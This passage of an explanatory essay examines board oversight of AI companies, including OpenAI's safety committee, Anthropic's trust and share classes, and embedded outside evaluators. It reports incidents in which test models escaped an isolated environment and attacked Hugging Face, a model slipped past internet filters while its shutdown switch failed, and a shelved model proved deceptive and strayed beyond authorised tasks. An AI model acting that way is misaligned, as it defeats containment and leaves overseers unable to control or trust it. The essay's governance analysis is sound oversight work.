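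Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second Foundation-only director. The Foundation also made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. He led alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on AI testing. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

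Under Fracassi and Tate's measure, Christiano is tied to Altman because he worked at the same company. But he is the opposite of the analysts who recommended a company's shares and then joined its board.

The other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, so they are supposed to supervise themselves. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Not For Private Gain counts six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One is Altman, who has invested in OpenAI's suppliers and partners. Taylor and D'Angelo run companies that use OpenAI's models, as do David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, who both joined in July 2026. The sixth, Adebayo Ogunlesi, leads an investment firm that is a partner in a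 $30 billion fund for AI data centres.

When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. But Kolter testified in Musk's case in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

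The committee's requests for delays are the best evidence that it does more than listen. That evidence would be stronger if the public knew which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. Because the requests met no pushback, they also don't show what would happen if Altman strongly disagreed.

### From a test result to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, sets out how a release decision should proceed:

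1. Staff test a model for dangerous abilities and compare the results with two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risks. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development as well.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends what safeguards the model needs.
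3. Altman, or someone designated to act for him, approves or rejects the recommendation.
4. The Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision and can halt the release.

If the advisory group recommended another month of work on the model described earlier, which may help someone make a biological weapon, Altman could reject the advice. Only the committee could then halt the release, at a point when the launch date is near and a halt would be most disruptive. According to the company's 2024 description, its leadership briefs the committee on the tests. If the briefing leaves out the advisory group's disagreement, the committee may never learn of it.

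The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the advisory group. This would give the decision to people who work for Altman, which may be no safer. A smaller change would be to send every recommendation, with any dissenting views, to the committee and the chief executive at the same time.

The framework dates from April 2025 and, as Not For Private Gain notes, left the safeguards for Critical models to be written later, before any model reached that level. By September 2026 OpenAI had designated its Astra model as having Critical abilities in cyber operations but had not updated the framework. The company had said in August that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

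OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026, and this is the one California can enforce under SB 53. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework mostly covers models released outside the company. The framework also omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical threshold, so OpenAI could break that promise without incurring SB 53's penalty for violating the framework.

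### How many directors joined under Altman

The level of co-option at OpenAI depends on the starting date used. Altman first became chief executive in 2019, returned to the job in November 2023 and rejoined the board in March 2024. The table treats Taylor as already on the board when Altman returned, because both arrived under the same agreement, and every director except Altman as independent.

| Counting from | Co-option, Foundation's board (11) | Co-option, company's board (9) | Non-co-opted independence, Foundation's board |
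|---|---|---|---|
| First appointment, 2019 | 82% | 78% | 9% |
| Return as chief executive, 2023 | 73% | 67% | 18% |
| Return to the board, 2024 | 55% | 44% | 36% |

The 2019 figure for the Foundation is about one standard deviation above the average for the companies Coles and colleagues studied. The 2023 date is probably a better guide to loyalty, because the directors who dismissed Altman joined before then, and he had no seat when the new board chose its first recruits. Even on that count, the Foundation's only directors who had joined by the time he returned are D'Angelo and Taylor, and both run companies that do business with OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the agreement, adds that D'Angelo owns shares in the chip maker Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract.

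Kolter and Christiano, the two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board, both count as co-opted, although they are probably among the least likely to defer to Altman on safety. The attorneys general required the Foundation to have such directors, but the existing board, which included Altman, chose them.

### The pauses and the shelved model

The incidents of 2026 mostly happened before release, where the committee's power is least clear. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, which draws on the company's own reports, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, staff repaired it and resumed testing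 three days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

So staff well below the board had to decide whether to stop, and they chose to carry on. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation, which gives it a role after the harm but not necessarily before it.

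In August OpenAI paused some training while it tightened security. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September a research model found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet, and that the switch meant to shut it down failed. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

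OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had found that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

According to news reports, the pause was OpenAI's decision, and one of its managers explained why the model was shelved. It is unclear whether the committee requested either decision, approved it or only heard about it. Christiano had joined 11 days before the September pause began, but the timing alone does not show that he influenced it.

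These decisions show that OpenAI's management will sometimes accept a commercial loss for safety, at least after its models have caused embarrassing incidents, but not that directors can force it to. Management may have shelved the model partly because it expected the committee to block it, just as Chinese companies seem to have dropped deals that some directors would have opposed. It may equally have decided on its own, and a chief executive can normally end a pause they started.

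### Three dismissed researchers write to the committee

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

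Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking a story to the press and say they worked within the company's norms at the time. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, in the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni says he discussed his work on industry-wide safety commitments with board members and senior executives. Wang says she accidentally opened a sensitive email because the IT department had failed to remove her access to an executive's inbox, and that she reported it within minutes.

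They fear that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. They ask OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors (it has since announced agreements with four), to avoid developing models that are harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for working with outside experts.

OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders can't judge who is right because the evidence is private. Even if the company had good grounds, the dismissals may make staff more cautious about talking directly to directors, and staff who do so are one of the committee's few sources of information that management does not control. OpenAI created an anonymous whistleblower hotline in 2024, which helps someone report a specific wrong but is a poor substitute for an open discussion of an ambiguous test.

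### The four conditions at OpenAI

| Condition | Board in November 2023 | Safety and Security Committee in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Strong: it could dismiss the chief executive | Strong for releases, unclear for training and internal use |
| Information | Weak: directors did not trust what they heard | Partial: the chair observes company meetings, but management gives the briefings |
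| Willingness | Strong | Shown for delays that nobody resisted, untested in a serious dispute |
| Making a decision hold | Failed within five days | Better protected on paper, untested |

The committee's weakest point is probably its access to information. Its members have other work, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The agreement obliges the company to provide the staff and resources the committee reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board has the final say on what is reasonable. Yet Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization".

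The committee could also lose a dispute inside the Foundation. If its 2024 members still serve alongside Christiano, it holds five of the board's 11 seats, and the other six directors could outvote it if they all agreed, for example to change its membership. Five of those six have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, by Not For Private Gain's count. The exception is Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, so the committee might depend on her vote in a close dispute.

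A halt would still be easier to sustain than the 2023 dismissal. The committee could point to test results, and the attorneys general have a legal interest in defending its authority. Directors in China dissented more when someone outside the boardroom would support them, and an attorney general could provide that support here. Staff might also be more sympathetic, since 394 of them signed a petition in favour of pacing the development of the most advanced AI.

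OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public, in 2027 or sooner, will put more pressure on these arrangements. The Foundation appoints the company's directors through a special class of stock, and its board can give up that right. The Foundation would have to give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a charter change that removed the right, but nine of its 11 board members also sit on the company's board.

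## Anthropic and the founder-controlled companies

Anthropic has already gone public, as OpenAI plans to do. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026. Seven of its founders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, choose three of its seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, chooses the other four.

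### Five classes of stock

Anthropic described these arrangements in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public. In the table, "general vote" means the vote on most matters put to shareholders, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
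| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Issuing more ordinary shares does not dilute the founders' 50.1%. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that Founder LLC votes as a majority of the seven founders decides, so any four of them can control its vote. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. On those figures, four founders who together own a little under 6% of Anthropic can win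 any general vote.

If no majority of the founders agrees, their votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders lose their share of the votes once fewer than three of the seven have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days. According to Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, the founders may also name confidential, ranked successors, so outsiders cannot know who might later help cast these votes.

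Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that two charities that own Anthropic shares have irrevocably given Dario Amodei the right to vote them in addition to his own.

### What the trust can do

Founder LLC controls the general vote but not the board. If the four directors elected by the trust voted to dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, the founders could keep him on the board, but they could not vote out the majority that had dismissed him.

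This protection from shareholder votes is valuable, but OpenAI's directors also had it in 2023, and Anthropic's staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four appointments needs an additional approval, which also makes the trust's majority slightly weaker than it looks. The trust can fill only three seats on its own, the same number as the founders.

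The trust has five positions, one of them vacant when Anthropic published its final prospectus. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

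Trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They advise the company's leaders and choose directors. If they thought a model too dangerous to release and the board disagreed, they would have to replace directors until at least four would vote to halt the release.

The trust could do this only if it learned of the danger early enough. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier charter, puts the notice for a sale of half or more of the voting power at five calendar days, which is little time to find, persuade and appoint a new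 director.

### Can anyone override the trust?

The trust's power over the board depends on how hard the trust is to change. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the lawyers who drafted the trust, a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The article presents this as a safeguard for stockholders in case the trustees act badly. It adds that the required supermajority would grow as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful.

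Critics replied that nobody outside the company could tell how strong the trust was, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that a few large investors might be able to abolish the trust whenever it became inconvenient, if the required supermajority was small enough. In October 2026, loops found nothing in the company's charter that would let other shareholders override the trust and concluded that the mechanism had to be in the trust agreement.

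The listing made much of this criticism outdated. Rijo reports that Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its prospectus, so the terms are now public. The largest outside investors also have less influence over such a vote than critics feared. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but their Class N shares carry no general vote.

Anthropic's founders and employees now seem to be the people best placed to override the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. He does not say what majority this would take. The founders would need the employees only if their own 50.1% of the vote were not enough, which is consistent with a supermajority rule or a separate vote of employees. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1%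 voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees would get stock with tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

If Mowshowitz is right, the trust depends on staff refusing to side with the founders in a dispute. OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023, and Anthropic's rules would give a similar alliance of staff and founders a legal way to win. Employees who leave for a competitor, even in protest, lose their Class E stock and therefore their vote.

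Still, on this reading the founders could not act alone. Employees, some of whom research the dangers in question, would have time to hear the trust's reasons. If the decision required three-quarters of the employees' votes, slightly more than a quarter of them could save the trust, whereas under simple majority rule saving it would take half.

### The president on the nominating committee

Anthropic is a controlled company, which exempts it from the usual requirement that only independent directors choose nominees. A Reuters report, published by KSL as *Who controls powerful AI?*, explains that this status comes from the trust's power over the board. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its two top managers, on its nominating and governance committee. The trust exists partly to check management, but its power over the board has allowed a top manager to help choose directors.

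Guo and Masulis's results suggest that keeping the chief executive off this committee matters. Daniela Amodei is not the chief executive, but she works for him and is his sister, so she would fail any test of independence from him.

Her seat probably matters less at Anthropic than it would at an ordinary company. The committee cannot block the four directors the trust elects, and the founders' votes decide the other three seats whatever the committee recommends. But the committee hears about new trustees in advance, so a president who dislikes a proposed trustee could object before the appointment, when persuading the trustees would be easiest.

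She also chairs the board. Anthropic has separated the roles of chair and chief executive, as the advocates of stricter boards recommend, but its chair is not independent of the chief executive. The trust elected the lead independent director, Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. If he could call a meeting and add items to its agenda without the chair's agreement, he could do much of what an independent chair would do in a stop decision.

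### Who would decide to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, governs how the company handles dangerous models. The first version required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Anthropic as saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind. Anthropic has since dropped the promise to pause on its own. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the company will slow the development of the most advanced AI only if the rest of the industry does too.

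Under the October 2024 version of the policy, staff tested a model and reported on its abilities and safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee, then made the final decision on whether to proceed. If they chose to proceed, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the trust before acting on it. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval after consultation with the trust.

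Under such rules, the board receives the information but does not have to approve the release. Dario Amodei and an officer who works for him could approve the release of the model that might help someone make a biological weapon, then send the file to the directors. To stop the release, the directors would have to step in without being asked, and probably quickly. If such a release required a board vote, inaction by the directors would delay it instead of letting it go ahead. Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus does not settle the matter.

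Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members when the company filed were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, who worked in the first Trump White House. The trust elected both. Novartis's drugs can kill people and need a regulator's approval, so Narasimhan has relevant experience of releases that depend on test results. Neither member is a specialist in AI safety, and they would need someone independent of management to tell them when a test is weak. METR's staff, who work inside Anthropic with much of an employee's access, might do that.

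When the board was full, the four directors elected by the trust could together overrule management. One of them, Jay Kreps, left in May 2026, and his seat was still vacant on 7 October. For at least four months, the trust therefore lacked the board majority it had a right to. Of the six remaining directors, the trust had elected three and shareholders three. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. He would have decided the matter if the three directors elected by the trust had voted to halt a release and the other three had voted against.

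### Why co-option says little about a founder's board

Dario Amodei has been chief executive since Anthropic began in 2021, so every independent director has joined during his tenure. Counting Daniela Amodei as a director from the start, four of the six directors on the October board were co-opted (67%). Non-co-opted independence was zero, and it will stay at zero for as long as he is chief executive, whomever the trust appoints.

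The co-option studies therefore offer little evidence on whether this board is stricter than another founder's. Sorting the same six directors by who elected them is more informative. Common shareholders had elected the two Amodeis, investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi, and the trust had elected Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. By this count, half the directors owed their seats to someone other than the founders or investors, and that share would rise to 57% (four of seven) once the trust filled its empty seat.

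Directors appointed by outsiders dissented more on the Chinese boards that Malenko and colleagues studied, where the appointing shareholders had money at stake, but the Israeli government's appointees rarely voted against management. The directors in Anthropic's trust seats might resemble either group, depending on how closely the trustees monitor them.

### Do the founders protect the mission?

Anthropic's prospectus describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The argument for giving them control is that ordinary shareholders, like those in the banking example, may gain from risks that fall mostly on other people. A public investor who wants an earlier release cannot vote out the directors who delayed it.

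The trust already provides much of this protection, because it elects most of the directors whatever shareholders want. The founders' share adds control over the other three seats and over shareholder proposals. It also makes the founders much stronger in any dispute with the trust. The founders' share is an advantage to people who worry mainly about investors and a drawback to those who worry mainly about the founders.

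Investors can also apply pressure without votes. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, and a long halt in releases could make those targets harder to meet. Zinner adds that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments, mostly for computing, fell due in the year after September 2026. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sale, so it could survive a delay but not an indefinite one. Zinner also points out that the existence of these contracts does not show that any supplier has used them to influence the company.

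Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of his or her Anthropic equity, which weakens the founders' financial interest in the company. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote. A person with control and little money at stake has less reason to rush a release for profit, but also loses less if the company is badly run.

Founders could also oppose a halt for reasons other than profit. According to Mowshowitz, the business plan in the prospectus centers on using AI to improve AI, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Founders who believe the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead could sincerely conclude that stopping would be more dangerous. The trust is most useful when the founders are sincere but may be wrong.

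### How independent are the trustees?

Anthropic says its trustees hold no equity, do not share in profits, and are paid only for their service. They therefore have no shares that would fall in value if the company delayed a model. Several directors of OpenAI's Foundation, by contrast, have commercial ties to the company or its market.

Anthropic's board, which included both Amodeis, chose the first five trustees in 2023, so the chief executive helped select the people who would later select most of his board. Only Shah remains of those five, and the trustees chose the other current members. But a body that elects its own successors can keep the outlook of its first members for a long time. Westphal and Zajac found that boards with more power than their chief executive tend to recruit people like themselves, and trustees may do the same.

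Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But if trustees can move to well-paid posts under the chief executive, they have something to lose by opposing him, even though they own no shares. Barring trustees from working for the company for a few years after they leave the trust would be a simple way to address this.

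Mowshowitz regards the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic describes its trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four serving at the listing come from global health, national security, economics and physics. They could choose directors who know more about AI than they do, but so far they have chosen experienced executives. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, now sits on OpenAI's safety committee.

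The empty seats are harder to defend, because a vacancy gave the chief executive the casting vote while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The trust may have needed time to find a director without commercial conflicts, since almost every large technology company now competes with Anthropic, supplies it or buys from it. The trust could keep a list of people who have already agreed to serve, or the charter could suspend the casting vote whenever one of the trust's seats is vacant.

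Some critics worry instead that the trustees are too hard to remove. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, has criticised such arrangements, and in Fortune (2026) he cited Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, as a warning of what happens when the world changes. After Unilever bought the company in 2000, a separate board kept authority over its social mission, and Unilever and the board later fought in court. Trustees who serve without a term limit could likewise become attached to outdated ideas about AI. Stockholders can remedy this by amending the trust, but they could also use that power to remove trustees who are right but inconvenient.

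When the founders leave and their share lapses, Anthropic's board will also divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. Shareholders would then need at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors they elect, which protects the board whether it is cautious or reckless. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company at that point.

### Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet

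Founder control is common among technology companies. According to data compiled by the finance professor Jay Ritter and cited by Lichtenberg, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founders have extra votes at three of Anthropic's main competitors, none of which has an outside body like the trust.

| Company | Who controls the general vote | Who can choose most directors | Could directors remove the person in charge? |
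|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders, with 50.1% | The trust | Yes, if all four directors elected by the trust agree, but staff could resist |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with more than half | Zuckerberg | Only until he replaced them |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Elon Musk, through supervoting shares | Musk | Only until he replaced them |
| Alphabet, owner of Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together | Page and Brin | They could remove the chief executive, but not the founders' control |

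Zuckerberg owns less than 15% of Meta's shares but has more than half the votes, and he is both chief executive and chair. The board can legally dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then elect directors who would reappoint him, so a director who wanted to halt a model would have to persuade him or resign. Jenter and Lewellen found founders no less likely than other chief executives to leave after poor results, but most founders do not hold a majority of the votes.

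SpaceX joined this group more recently. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) identifies it as the owner of xAI, which makes the Grok models. Before listing in June 2026, SpaceX adopted two classes of stock that gave Musk supervoting shares. Its directors also oversee rockets and satellites, so they have to divide their time between those businesses and AI safety.

Alphabet differs because its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, does not control the votes. Page and Brin, who both sit on the board, each held roughly a quarter of them in 2025, and together slightly more than half. If they supported a halt that Pichai opposed, the board could enforce it by dismissing him, and no shareholder could bring him back. If they opposed a halt, the other directors would be in much the same position as Meta's directors.

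Alphabet shows a second way co-option can mislead. Pichai became its chief executive in December 2019, and most of the directors in 2025 had joined before then, so by the usual measure its board is much less co-opted than Anthropic's. This is a fair guide to the board's independence from Pichai, but not from the two founders. All of those directors joined under the founders, who can vote them out.

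OpenAI's safety committee can veto a release, but none of the three companies is known to have given its directors that power. The safety policies that Meta and Google DeepMind published in 2025 left decisions about dangerous models to managers and internal review councils. The boards keep their general authority under company law, but nothing requires management to bring them a decision before a launch.

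One advantage of founder control is that a founder who decides a model is too dangerous can halt it, accept the loss, and ignore any shareholders who object. Zuckerberg and Musk can do this more easily than the head of a company with dispersed ownership. But public safety then depends on the judgement of one person, whom the company's directors can advise but cannot overrule for long.

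## Directors and inspectors that management does not choose

A founder with most of the votes can replace any nominating committee, and at other companies the existing board nominates the committee's members. Some countries therefore let employees, minority shareholders or regulators choose some of a company's directors. AI companies have also begun to admit outside inspectors, who can tell directors things that a chief executive might leave out.

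### Directors whom employees elect

Large German companies have an executive board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which appoints, monitors and can dismiss the executives. Employees elect a third of the supervisory board at companies with 500 to 2,000 staff and half of it at larger ones, where the shareholders' side has a tie-breaking vote.

Germany dropped the one-third rule for stock corporations that incorporated after 10 August 1994, unless they later passed 500 employees, but kept it for older ones. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Jäger, Schoefer and Heining used this change as a natural experiment, comparing wages at companies that incorporated shortly before and shortly after the cutoff. They also compared limited liability companies of the same ages, whose rules did not change, to check whether founding date alone affected wages.

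Worker directors had no detectable effect on wages. Jäger and Schoefer (2026) report in a later summary, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, that the data rule out an effect larger than about 4%. Companies with worker directors had, if anything, slightly more capital relative to their size, although some economists had predicted that worker directors would drain companies of money and discourage investment. The study did not examine how boards treated their chief executives, so it is only indirect evidence about monitoring. If a third of the seats was not enough to change pay, which employees care about a great deal, it probably would not often be enough to overturn a chief executive's plans either. One of Jäger and Schoefer's explanations is that shareholders' representatives can always outvote the worker directors.

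Results from other countries are similar. In 1991, Finland gave employees at companies with at least 150 staff a right to representation. Wages and productivity at these companies rose relative to smaller companies, wages only slightly and productivity by more. Finnish companies negotiate the form of representation with their staff, and often agree to exchange information rather than give staff a share of the votes. A study of large French companies after a 2015 reform also found small effects, although French labour relations are more hostile.

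A minority of directors can still affect the outcome when the others are divided. On a board of nine, three worker directors who want to halt a release need two of the other six to join them. If management had chosen all nine directors, five of them would have to oppose the chief executive to halt it.

Employees of an AI company often learn of a worrying test result before the directors do, so directors elected by employees could bring the news to the board. But OpenAI's staff sided almost unanimously with Sam Altman in 2023, and many owned shares. An election among all employees might also choose someone popular who knows little about safety. The safety staff could elect one director instead, but the chief executive would still influence hiring for that group. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer describe two broader American bills from 2018, the Reward Work Act and the Accountable Capitalism Act, which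 would have given workers 33–40% of the board seats at large companies. Neither became law.

### Directors who need approval from minority shareholders or a regulator

Italy requires listed companies to reserve at least one board seat for a candidate from a list submitted by minority shareholders. Israel requires most public companies to have at least two "external directors". Electing one ordinarily takes a majority of the votes cast by shareholders with no tie to the controlling shareholder. External directors serve three-year terms, and companies can remove them only on narrow grounds. Since 2011, a shareholder with 1% of the votes has been able to propose a second term even if the controlling shareholder objects.

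The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani have proposed something similar for controlled companies in the United States, where public investors would get a say in choosing some of the independent directors. Under such a rule, Mark Zuckerberg could no longer choose or remove every Meta board member by himself.

Both the Italian and the Israeli rules make some directors less dependent on whoever controls the company, but neither gives those directors a majority. The rules also don't address the conflict in the banking example, where shareholders gain from a gamble while other people bear the losses. Investors in an AI company may want a release sooner than its founder does.

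British banks need a regulator's approval before a new chair, or a new head of the risk, audit, pay or nominating committee, can start work. For most other outside directors, the bank only has to notify the regulator and confirm that they are fit for the role. The regulator can insist on relevant experience, but the bank still picks the candidate, so a chief executive could propose competent friends.

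A regulator can also approve an unsuitable director. Britain's previous financial regulator approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, as chair of the Co-operative Bank in 2010. Three years later the bank was £1.5 billion short of capital. An AI regulator could make worse mistakes, because it would have no long record of failures from which to learn what makes a safety director competent.

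The effects of these approval rules are hard to measure because each rule applied to nearly all the companies it covered at about the same time. Researchers therefore lack a comparison group like the one the German cutoff provided. The case for the rules rests mainly on the incentives they create and on the voting records from China.

### Inspectors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside testers used to examine AI models mostly just before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It wants outsiders to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

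In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to its internal AI tools. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised such access in September. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

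METR previously had weaker rights. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. Anthropic shared some non-public material for that review.

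With more access, METR disagreed with Anthropic about the company's own early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Directors need to hear about disputes like this, which a briefing from management could easily omit.

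According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to leave out. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they cannot check METR's reasoning as directors with the full version could.

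OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November. The assessors' announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, describe the terms, as do the extracts in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months. Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own evidence, to publish what employees tell it |
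| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | First phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks. Cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet,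 that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

The terms most useful to the board are in the Transluce agreement. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. But the Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take a complaint directly to it. The committee will therefore have some information about internal models that the public, and perhaps some managers, would not want it to rely on. Anthropic's trustees and safety committee would need the same unredacted access for METR's work to be equally useful to them.

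The inspectors' independence is also in dispute. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, has close social ties to Anthropic's staff, and has no authority that the company cannot withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. By the standard that Fracassi and Tate applied to directors, many of these inspectors would count as connected.

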